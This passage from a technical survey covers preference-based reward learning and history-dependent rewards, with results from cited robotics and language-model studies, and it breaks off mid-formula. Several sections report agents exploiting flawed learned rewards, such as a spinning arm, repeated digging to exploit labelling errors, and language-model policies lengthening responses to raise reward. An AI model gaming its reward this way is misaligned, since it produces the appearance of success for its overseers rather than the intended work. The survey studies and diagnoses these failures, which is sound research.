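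The researchers recorded trajectories from an expert policy while replacing between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of trajectories by their true returns. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. The researchers fitted a Markov reward network to each set, trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and compared that policy with a reference policy trained on the true reward. The table gives the results for the largest set, averaged over three runs.

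| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs ordered correctly (%) | 96.6 | 97.6 | 92.8 |
| Learned return, new policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, reference policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, new policy | -42.7 | -27.4 | -47.2 |
| True return, reference policy | -5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, new policy (%) | 10 | 60 | 1 |
| Success, reference policy (%) | 83 | 99 | 97 |

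In all three tasks, the learned reward ranks the new policy above the much better reference policy. The learning algorithm did find behaviour that scores highly, so the fault lies in the reward. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In most of the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the face from the front, so the network learned to reward moving backwards, even past the mouth and behind the head. More comparisons raised the success rate in Feeding from 6 to 60 per cent, but in Itch Scratching it never exceeded about 1 per cent.

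Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- **Distractor features.** Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher, such as joint angles and angular velocities, had no effect on the true reward. The more of them the researchers left in, the worse the policy became. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the position of the spoon relative to the mouth is relevant and the network had only misread it.
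- **Noise.** The researchers simulated evaluators who followed the Bradley-Terry formula, gave less weight to early steps, skipped pairs of poor trajectories, or gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. The policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high. In one case, a network with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to a worse policy than one with 98.5.
- **Partial observability.** When the reward network could not see the food in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent in a matching test where the network saw all the relevant features. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food.
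- **Network size.** A larger reward network was closer to the true reward on the recorded behaviour but further from it on the behaviour of the policy trained on it.

Most of these results concern the current state. The spinning, the misread distance and the hidden food all involve features of a single step, and none of the networks had a learned memory. When the evaluator gives less weight to early steps, their comparisons depend on timing, but the rewards being weighted are still Markov.

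Itch Scratching is the task most relevant to history. A scratch counts only if the tool touches a point far enough from its previous contact without pressing too hard. The network was therefore given the tool's position and force at the previous step, a one-step memory. It still failed to learn what a scratch was, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved dramatically with an added input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. In this case the network needed the event labeled, not just the right facts stored, which is an argument for reward machines when somebody can define the events.

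### Earlier work on fixed data and new agents

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid tasks with deliberate spurious features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and calms when it stops. Recorded agents often walk straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success, and a network may learn to reward standing still anywhere. The ripples result from recent movement, but the network can detect them from the current observation. In the other three tasks, during training, the goal is usually in the same place or the key is usually yellow.

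Their method, IMPEC, sorts trajectories into a ranked list. It repeatedly picks the trajectory whose rank would reveal the most about the network's weights, collects comparisons to find its place, and adds all the comparisons that the list implies. This raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava, mainly because fewer runs settled on the wrong feature. It made almost no difference on a task with doors. The overall evidence is weak because there were only five runs per task. IMPEC chooses from recorded trajectories, so it could not have collected comparisons of "right door, key" if no agent had done that.

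Researchers usually report only the performance of the agent trained alongside a learned reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) also froze the reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. For a simulated running robot, they fitted the reward to 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments. The longer they trained the original agent between rounds of comparisons, the better it became, but the worse the new agents did.

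They suspect that the well-trained agent produced mostly good segments, so the reward was trained on little data about how to get from bad behaviour to good. In a grid task, new agents trained on the average of five reward networks did no worse than the original agent, but some of those trained on a single network earned almost nothing. All these rewards were Markov. A reward with memory could be more fragile, because a new agent's clumsy first attempts would produce whole histories missing from the network's training data.

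### Asking evaluators for their reasons

Two papers from 2026 ask evaluators why they prefer a trajectory. Hwang and colleagues combine each comparison with a sentence such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. Their method, ReCouPLe, splits the trajectory's vector into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

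$$\phi_{\parallel}(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_{\parallel}(\tau).$$

Multiplying each part by a vector for the task description gives two rewards that add up to the total. The loss requires the reward along $\psi$ to explain the preference by itself. In the stricter version of the method, the loss also pushes the remaining reward to be equal for the two trajectories. A third term keeps the reward along $\psi$ from making up the entire total.

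In the main test, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The researchers swapped the colours for testing. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ordered correctly after training on both tasks together.

| Method | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
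| Comparisons only | 60.0 | 82.0 |
| Reasons as an extra prediction target | 62.0 | 80.0 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0 | 94.0 |

The gain was larger with camera images. After training on four tasks, ReCouPLe ordered 96 per cent of the colour-swapped picking pairs correctly, compared with 53 per cent when training used comparisons alone. The version without images still reached 78 per cent on picking when a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. However, a program wrote all the reasons, and they were always correct.

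The reasons also worked partly because of the choice of tasks. The network that produces $\phi(\tau)$ is trainable, so if the larger cube were red in every task, the loss would not prevent the network from representing redness along the direction for "larger". To prevent this, the same reason has to appear in a task with the opposite colours. In the example with two doors, "because it had the key" would not rule out the left door as the explanation unless another comparison with that reason involved an agent that entered by the right door.

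In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people answered 350 queries about a simulated off-road robot and marked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward network has a second output that predicts these reasons from the average of its step features. The researchers also tested a regularisation penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes between steps. They added the learned reward to the ordinary task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2, and three people compared the resulting behaviour without knowing which policy had produced it.

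| Training of the reward | Success at 0.1 (%) | Preferred at 0.1 (%) | Success at 0.2 (%) | Preferred at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7 | 33.1 | 65.0 | 23.1 |
| With reasons | 73.3 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| With regularisation | 75.0 | 68.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| With both | 78.3 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 80.0 |

Adding reasons to the comparisons gave better results than comparisons alone, but regularisation without reasons did about as well or better in most cases. It also takes none of the evaluators' time. But its penalty on sudden changes could do harm when the reward depends on memory, because the reward for reaching the treasure with the key should appear suddenly. The experiment did not include a spurious feature, so it does not show whether the tags reduce causal confusion.

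Neither paper tested a reward with memory. The off-road model scores each step separately, and ReCouPLe combines features that it computes separately for each step. If ReCouPLe just sums these features, as the earlier work it follows does, it cannot tell the two trajectories on the ring apart, whatever reasons evaluators give. A recurrent network could replace this part of the model, but the reasons would then have to guide what the network stores, possibly many steps before the reward.

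### Four tests for a fitted model

*Comparing trajectories from other policies* is the test that takes the least work. The team trains the model on trajectories from some agents and tests it on trajectories from others, such as agents trained with a different learning algorithm or scripted to take unusual routes. The result is worrying if accuracy drops much more for the model with memory than for a Markov model on the same pairs. A drop in both may only mean that the new pairs are harder. With 200 pairs in each test set, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is nearly three standard errors.

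The test set should include pairs of trajectories of equal length and pairs from equally skilled agents. If accuracy falls to near 50 per cent on either kind while evaluators still have clear preferences, the model has probably learned to recognise length or skill. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) ran a related check by training agents on a flat reward of 1 per step. These agents earned moderate to good scores on several Atari games, so success on those games is weak evidence of what a learned reward contains. They failed on two games in which an agent can prolong the episode by doing nothing.

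*Edited histories* test the model's memory of particular facts by changing one earlier fact and keeping the final steps the same, as in the four probes with the doors. Producing the edited trajectory in a simulator is better than splicing recordings, because a splice may contain a jump that never occurs in real data. Useful edits include removing the key, changing the door, and adding a detour or a wait. Early and colleagues used the last kind of edit to find that their network's memory drifted. The model fails the test if removing the key leaves the reward at the treasure unchanged, or if an edit that evaluators consider irrelevant changes that reward. A change of 0.4 in the return turns a 50/50 prediction into 60/40.

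*A memory reset* needs no new trajectories. The team replays a recorded success and sets the memory back to its starting value partway through. In the example with the doors, a reset between the door and the key should make no difference, because the agent hasn't picked up the key yet. If the reward at the treasure drops from 2.2 to 0, the memory was storing the door. If it drops to 1.1, the memory was storing both the door and the key. A reset between the key and the treasure should remove the reward. If the reward remains, the network is inferring possession of the key from something in the current state, such as the agent's position.

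The network may not have been trained with a starting memory in the middle of an episode, so a strange result after a reset does not prove a fault. Swapping the memory vectors of two trajectories that differ only in the key avoids this problem. For a transformer, removing the earlier steps from its window has the same effect as a reset.

*Training a new agent* on the frozen reward takes the most resources of any test, but it can expose spurious features that nobody thought of. The team should repeat it from several random starting points and ask evaluators to compare the results with good recorded trajectories. It is a worrying sign if the new agent has a higher learned return than the recorded successes but evaluators prefer the successes, as Tien and colleagues found. If evaluators prefer the successes and the new agent's learned return is also low, the learning algorithm may have failed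 to optimise a sound reward. A policy can also pick up bad habits even when the reward is correct, as Suau and colleagues showed. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) later found that scoring actions relative to the average for the current state reduces this problem.

Trajectories that fail a test are good ones to ask the evaluators about. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), a policy that did nothing in the game Seaquest had a high average predicted return, and adding one ranked example of it to the data corrected its ranking. But new errors can replace the old ones. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues added comparisons with ten trajectories from the latest policy and updated the reward and the policy, but the policy still performed poorly. A team that repairs a reward this way should rerun the tests on the new version.

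## Training a policy on a reward with memory

Adding the memory state to the environment state makes a history-dependent reward Markov again, so an agent that sees both can use any standard learning algorithm. For a reward machine, the result is a decision process called the product, which Toro Icarte and colleagues define over pairs of an environment state $s$ and a machine state $u$. An action $a$ leads from the pair $(s,u)$ to the pair $(s',u')$ with probability

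$$p'(s',u'\mid s,u,a)=\begin{cases}p(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta(u,L(s,a,s')),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the labelling function and $\delta$ is the machine's transition rule.

### The key and the treasure on a grid

Suppose the key is in the top-left corner of a five-by-five grid. A wall blocks the right side of that corner, so the agent can enter it only from the cell below. The agent starts in that cell, the doorway. The treasure is in the bottom-right corner, and reaching it with the key earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The machine has three states, "no key", "has key" and "finished", so the product has $25\times3=75$ states. Only 49 of them can occur. For example, the agent cannot be in the key's cell without the key.

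At the doorway, the agent should go up if it doesn't have the key and down if it does. An agent that sees only its position has to treat both cases the same way. If it always goes up, it moves back and forth between the doorway and the key until time runs out. If it always goes down, it reaches the treasure without the key.

Choosing at random in the doorway helps a little. Suppose the agent goes up from the doorway 90 per cent of the time and heads for the treasure from every other cell. It fetches the key in 90 per cent of episodes, but then returns to the key's cell nine more times on average, which adds 18 steps to a trip that should take nine. The agents without memory in Early and colleagues' experiments had the same problem.

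### Replaying each step from every machine state

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,u,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in the pair $(s,u)$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,u,a)\leftarrow Q(s,u,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',u',a')-Q(s,u,a)\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. If the episode ends, the target is just $r$.

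Used this way, Q-learning has to learn the route to the treasure separately for each machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this with counterfactual experiences. The agent would have moved from $s$ to $s'$ whatever state the machine was in, and the machine's rules give the reward and next machine state in each case. One real step therefore provides one update for every machine state.

Suppose an agent without the key steps right into the treasure's cell. All estimates start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

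| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state | Target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No key (the real step) | 0 | No key | 0 | 0 |
| Has key (the replay) | 1 | Finished | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent later steps right into the cell next to the treasure, the replay from "has key" has a target of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, which raises that estimate to 0.225. The agent can therefore learn the way to the treasure before it has ever held the key.

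Q-learning with these replays still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. The learning algorithm must use experience that its current policy did not produce, which rules out PPO in its usual form. Replays also produce false experience if the key opens a door. An agent without the key bumps into the door, and replaying the bump from "has key" teaches the agent that the door stays shut even when it has the key.

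In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, counterfactual experiences outperformed ordinary learning on the product in every domain. With them, a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points averaged nine laps per episode. Counterfactual experiences helped less when the same robot had to reach a single distant point through a chain of six machine states. Only reaching that point earned the large reward, so replaying earlier steps rarely produced it. The method also requires one update per machine state at each step, although a computer can run these updates in parallel.

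A recurrent network's memory is a vector of real numbers, so there is no short list of states from which to replay each step. A team could replay each step from a sample of stored vectors, running the network once for each, but the updates would help only if the agent later had a similar vector. Many pairings of a vector with a step would also be impossible. If the vector also records being at the treasure, as in the best network of Early and colleagues, pairing it with a cell on the other side of the grid gives the network an input unlike anything in its training data.

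### Learning the environment's transitions once

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) applies the same idea to an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Its algorithm, QR-Max, extends an older algorithm, R-Max. R-Max counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold, R-Max assigns the action the highest possible value in that state, which encourages the agent to try it. Once the count reaches the threshold, R-Max estimates the transition probabilities from the counts and computes a new policy.

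When R-Max runs on the product, it has to reach the sample threshold for each environment state and action separately in every machine state. QR-Max keeps one set of counts for the environment and another for the machine. With the paper's threshold of 39 and four actions, R-Max would need up to $25\times3\times4\times39=11{,}700$ samples on the key grid. QR-Max would need 3,900 for the environment and at most 75 for the machine, because each transition of a deterministic machine is known once it has occurred. With ten machine states, the totals would be 39,000 for R-Max and 4,150 for QR-Max.

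Trapasso and colleagues proved that, with high probability, QR-Max acts nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. They also tested it on delivery tasks in which actions sometimes had unintended results. The table shows the number of training steps, averaged over ten runs, before a statistical test could no longer distinguish the agent's policy from the optimal one. QR-Max observes the machine's current state but has to learn its transitions. A second version is given the transitions and adds counterfactual experiences. It is the fairer comparison with counterfactual Q-learning, which is also given the transitions.

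| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max, machine known | R-Max | Counterfactual Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10×10 grid | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
| Office with obstacles, 12×9 grid | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze with two coffee machines, 15×15 grid | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

Separating the counts reduced the number of steps by a factor of 3 to 11 compared with R-Max. When both methods knew the reward machine, counterfactual Q-learning needed 39 and 72 times as many steps as QR-Max on the first two tasks. In the maze it needed about 1,760 times as many, but this gap reflects differences in exploration more than in memory. Q-learning spent most of its training on the nearer coffee machine, which gave a reward of 1, while the farther one gave 1,000.

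The method requires a finite set of actions, and its basic version also requires a finite set of states. For continuous states, Trapasso and colleagues group similar observations into buckets. On continuous versions of two grid tasks, the method with buckets came close to the best performance after about 50 episodes, while a neural network trained with Q-learning needed more than 500.

### Learning a reward from an automaton's rankings

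In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) start with an automaton, use it instead of a human evaluator to rank trajectories, and learn a reward from the rankings. The usual approach is to infer an automaton from comparisons. They want to spare designers from choosing a numerical reward for every transition, since badly chosen numbers can lead to unintended behaviour.

They propose two rules for scoring a trajectory $\tau$. The first is

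$$\text{score}(\tau)=w_sN_s(\tau)-w_d\,d(\tau),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in the right order and $d$ is the distance from the trajectory's last position to the next subgoal. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$. With weights of 10 and 1, an agent that has the key and stops four cells from the treasure scores 6. An agent that stops at the treasure without the key scores -8, because the key is eight cells away.

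The other rule needs a teacher, which is an agent that has already learned the same task in a simpler environment. It gives each automaton transition the average of the teacher's Q-values for the steps that caused it. A trajectory's score is the sum of these values:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=\sum_t Q_{\text{dfa}}(q_t,\sigma_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the automaton state and $\sigma_t$ is the label it reads.

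Alinejad and colleagues use only the order of the scores to fit a reward over environment states, automaton states and actions. The loss falls to zero once the higher-ranked trajectory's return exceeds the lower-ranked one's by a fixed margin. In the static variant, they fit the reward once to trajectories of random actions and then train the policy. In the dynamic variant, they repeatedly rank the current policy's trajectories, update the reward and retrain the policy.

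#### The optimality theorem

The theorem covers finite environments and has four conditions:

- If the automaton ranks one trajectory above another, its true return is higher by at least some fixed amount.
- Some reward over environment states, automaton states and actions reproduces the true order of the relevant trajectories.
- With high probability, the learned return is within $\varepsilon_r$ of the true return for most of the sampled trajectories.
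- Q-learning tries every action in every pair of states infinitely often.

The resulting policy is then, with high probability, within $\varepsilon_r+\varepsilon_t$ of the best possible value, where $\varepsilon_t$ accounts for the remaining trajectories.

The theorem assumes that the learned returns are close to the true ones, which is most of what a designer would want it to prove. Rankings without noise fix only the order of the returns, so even unlimited rankings cannot ensure that the learned values are close. In the static variant, closeness on most of the sampled trajectories is also weak protection, because a trained policy behaves very differently from the random one that produced the sample.

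#### Results

Alinejad and colleagues tested both variants of the distance-based rule on four small grids, a simulated car collecting items on hilly terrain, and a warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The baselines were a handwritten reward, a reward machine, and LPOPL, a method based on temporal logic. They mainly measured reward per cumulative training step, which they plotted as curves. The dynamic variant eventually became the most efficient method on two of the grids, and both variants were competitive on the other two. Both variants beat all the baselines on the car and warehouse tasks.

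The baselines were weaker than they could have been. The reward machine baseline used plain Q-learning on the product, without counterfactual experiences. The paper also gives two different sets of rewards for this baseline, with 1 for each correct transition in the main text and 5 in the appendix. The formula for LPOPL's shaping reward gives higher values to automaton states farther from success, but the text describes the opposite. More importantly, none of the baselines received the distance to the next subgoal, so the experiments don't show whether the advantage came from learning from rankings or from this extra information.

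The researchers tested the teacher-based rule on larger grids with the same subgoals. Agents that used the teacher's values learned faster than agents that did not. In a check on 200 partial trajectories, the agent finished the task 94 per cent of the time when it continued from the end of a high-scoring trajectory, and 73 per cent of the time when it continued from the end of a low-scoring one.

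#### What the detour gains and loses

The learned reward can guide the agent at every step, while a plain reward machine may give a reward only at the end. The method could also make a preference automaton usable for training. Rahmani and Fu infer an automaton for their garden robot that has ranks but no rewards. Fitting a reward to its rankings would give an agent something to maximise, though pairs of incomparable outcomes would have to be left out.

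In return, the designer replaces a known rule with a fitted approximation, which can be wrong about trajectories outside the training data. The designer must still choose some settings, including the two weights, the margin and the measure of distance. In the five-by-five grid, straight-line counting puts the cell to the right of the key one step away, although the wall makes the actual path three steps long.

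The distance could also be used directly, without fitting a reward. In a task with a fixed order of subgoals, the distance-based score depends only on the final position and automaton state, so it could serve as the function $\Phi$ in potential shaping, with a value of 0 wherever an episode ends. This would reward progress at every step without changing the optimal policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested a similar technique that computes $\Phi$ from the reward machine alone. It helped Q-learning on grids but did not help in continuous environments.

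### When the memory is wrong

These training methods assume that the memory is correct. A memory learned from data can fail in three ways, and each should look different in the training curves. To see the difference, a team needs to plot the learned return alongside the share of sampled episodes that evaluators judge successful.

#### Histories outside the data

As a policy improves, it produces histories that are absent from the reward model's training data. Suppose that an episode lasts 100 steps, that an agent gets a reward for every step it spends at the treasure after bringing the key there, and that the recorded agents took about 60 steps to bring it. A trained agent takes nine steps and stays for the other 91. The training data contain no stay that long, so they don't constrain how a recurrent network's memory behaves towards the end of the stay.

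The learned return would then keep rising while the success rate levels off or falls. The gap should grow gradually and start at different times in different runs, because each policy drifts from the data differently. With a reward machine, a team can at least list the transitions that never occurred in the data and check them by hand.

#### Errors that accumulate

A wrong memory state at one step affects every later step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, use the example of a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot but cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. The robot estimates a 60 per cent chance of gold in a cell that contains pyrite. If it treats anything above 50 per cent as certain, digging there moves the reward machine to "has gold", and the state is still wrong when the robot reaches the depot.

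Tracking a probability for each machine state can also go wrong. If the robot digs in that cell five times and treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to $1-0.4^5$, or 99 per cent. Digging in the same place again reveals nothing new, so the belief should stay at 60 per cent. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that agents exploited labelling errors by digging repeatedly in the same square. Li and colleagues avoid the double counting by training a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history.

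An agent could exploit the drifting memory in Early and colleagues' network in a similar way, by waiting at the treasure without the key.

Accumulated errors may look like a success rate that stops improving too early in the ordinary training curve. Plotting success against episode length is more informative because errors build up over long episodes. If a detector falsely reports the key in 1 per cent of steps, the machine has a 39 per cent chance of wrongly entering "has key" within 50 steps.

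#### A wrong transition

A mistake in a reward machine has the same effect every time, so an agent can exploit it repeatedly. Suppose each delivery to the treasure should earn 1 and use up the key, and the episode continues for 100 steps. The learned machine lacks the transition back to "no key". On the five-by-five grid, an agent that follows the intended task makes its first delivery at step 9 and another every 16 steps, for a total reward of 6. An agent that stays at the treasure earns 1 at every step from step 9, for a total of 92. Counterfactual experiences make this mistake easier for the agent to find, because every visit to the treasure trains the policy on the faulty transition, even if the agent has no key.

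The sign of a faulty transition is a sudden jump in the learned return, here from about 6 to about 92, to a level that is impossible on the intended task. The same jump should appear in most runs, since they all use the same machine. Counting how often each transition occurs per episode would identify the faulty one.

One remedy is to revise the machine during training. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, learns a new machine whenever the agent produces an episode whose outcome probably contradicts the current machine. If the machine was learned from comparisons, the environment usually does not provide outcomes, so evaluators have to keep judging new episodes while the policy trains.

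## Scoring whole responses in language-model training

A language model's response is also a trajectory, and its steps are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. This number replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula.

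The reward model is normally a language model with a new output layer, or head, that computes the score from the network's internal vector at the last token. The embedding-space LSTM of Early and colleagues had the same design, and its step rewards were poor because training corrected only the final output. Scores from applying a reward model's head partway through a response have the same weakness.

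### One action or many

In the bandit view, the whole response is a single action. The language model receives a prompt $x$, picks a response $y$ from all possible responses, gets the reward $r(x,y)$ and stops.

In the token-level view, each token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, so choosing a token appends it to the state. The reward model's score arrives with the last token. Each token also carries a penalty for departing from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that standard practice is inconsistent, because developers learn the reward as if the whole response were one action but then optimise it token by token.

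The reward is Markov in both views. The token-level state contains the entire history, so the final reward depends only on the current state and action, however complicated the score is. This is the memory-state form with the full history as the memory, and it can represent any return function. The same reward is history-dependent if the state holds less than the full history, such as a single token, a sentence, one turn of a conversation, or a context with its beginning cut off.

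The distinction still rules out some simpler models. Suppose a prompt asks what happened to Sam, and the response has three tokens. "She hurt herself" and "He hurt himself" are good responses, while "She hurt himself" and "He hurt herself" are bad ones. Together, the two good responses contain the same tokens as the two bad ones, so fixed scores for separate tokens cannot make both good responses score higher than both bad ones, as in the two-state counterexample of Abel and colleagues.

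Scoring each sentence separately also fails when a response promises three reasons and gives two. In a conversation, an otherwise excellent recipe with peanuts may be dangerous if the user mentioned an allergy ten turns earlier. To score order, consistency and whether a response delivers what it promised, a model needs the earlier text or a summary that preserves the relevant part.

### Token rewards in direct preference optimisation

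Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from a known formula for the policy that best trades off reward against the penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

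$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. DPO therefore puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the evaluators' answers.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each token:

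$$\hat r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues show why these terms can serve as token rewards. Let $V(s)$ be the best expected total of future reward minus penalty from state $s$, with a value of 0 at the end of a response. For the best policy, the value of choosing token $a_t$ is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_{t+1}),$$

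and its probability satisfies $\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$. Combining the two equations gives

$$\hat r_t=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This is potential shaping with $V$ as the potential, so the intermediate values cancel. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the sum telescopes to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0).$$

Two responses to the same prompt share $V(s_0)$, so the implied token rewards predict the same preferences as the original ones.

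#### Three tokens with numbers

In the example about Sam, let a response earn 1 if the pronouns match and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta=1$. The reference model starts with "She" or "He" equally often and always continues with "hurt". After "She hurt" it writes "herself" 90 per cent of the time, but after "He hurt" it writes "himself" only 50 per cent of the time. The values are

$$V(\text{She hurt})=\log(0.9e+0.1)=0.935,$$
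$$V(\text{He hurt})=\log(0.5e+0.5)=0.620.$$

The value before the first token is $\log(0.5e^{0.935}+0.5e^{0.620})=0.790$. The table shows the implied reward for each token.

| Response | First token | "hurt" | Last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hurt herself | 0.145 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.210 |
| He hurt himself | -0.170 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| She hurt himself | 0.145 | 0 | -0.935 | -0.790 |
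| He hurt herself | -0.170 | 0 | -0.620 | -0.790 |

Good responses score 1 higher than bad ones, as they should. The evaluator has no preference between "She" and "He", but "She" has a higher implied reward because the reference model is more likely to finish the sentence correctly after it. An implied token reward therefore depends on the reference model as well as the evaluator, and a high one doesn't show that the evaluator liked the token.

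#### What remains undetermined

The original token rewards remain unknown. The evaluator's point for a match could be assigned entirely to the last token. The rewards could also include an extra 5 for the opening pronoun and an extra −5 for the last token. Both versions have the same returns, best policy and table of implied rewards.

In the language model, this freedom corresponds to adding a constant to all the logits at a given token, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit at the second token changes no probability. But if the logits are read as values of $Q$, this change moves 5 points of the underlying reward from the first token to the second.

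If $\beta$ and the reference model are known, unlimited noisy comparisons of all responses would determine the returns, therefore the best policy, and therefore the implied rewards. But real data cover very few possible responses, and each comparison constrains only the total rewards of two responses. How the trained model divides a total among the tokens therefore depends on how it generalises.

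To test whether the division was sensible, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and "entry level" to "management". The implied rewards changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but one example does not show how often the method finds the right tokens.

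They also used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, the summaries' win rate against the human-preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 per cent. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer.

### Length bias

Length is the simplest spurious feature of a sequence, since tracking it requires remembering only a count of tokens. Longer responses often contain more useful information, so length partly predicts quality in the training comparisons. A reward model can fit many of them by rewarding length, and the policy can then get a higher reward by adding words without adding information.

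Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined how reward models use such features. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of each of two collections of human comparisons, then compared its predictions for a pair with and without that pair in the training data. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple differences such as length and whether a response complied with the request.

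The effect on trained policies can be large. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) grouped responses from before and after reinforcement learning by length, in 20-token ranges. Reward rose only a little within each group, and most of the gain came from a shift towards longer responses. Rewarding length alone gave results comparable to the standard method's.

#### Newer models can have the opposite bias

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured length bias in five reward models. Each school mathematics question in the test had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

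An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose verbose correct answers less often than concise ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of verbose answers and of concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every vector $v$ before the head computed the score:

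$$v'=v-(p\cdot v)\,p.$$

On a separate benchmark, this reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model. It raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer models, which was the right direction because that model penalised verbosity. A model can therefore penalise length when the content is fixed, even if its rewards correlate positively with length across different prompts.

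The correction also helped when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question. Averaged over the five models, the size of the correlation within a question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

#### A penalty that moves the problem

Subtracting a fixed amount per token is simpler. *CoLD* (2025) lists this linear penalty alongside methods that learn a separate length component or subtract the average reward of responses of similar length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) adds a linear length term to the loss when fitting the reward model, so that the rest of the model can capture quality. It also balances the lengths in the training sample.

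Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what a linear penalty does to a policy. They trained a language model with three billion parameters on

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

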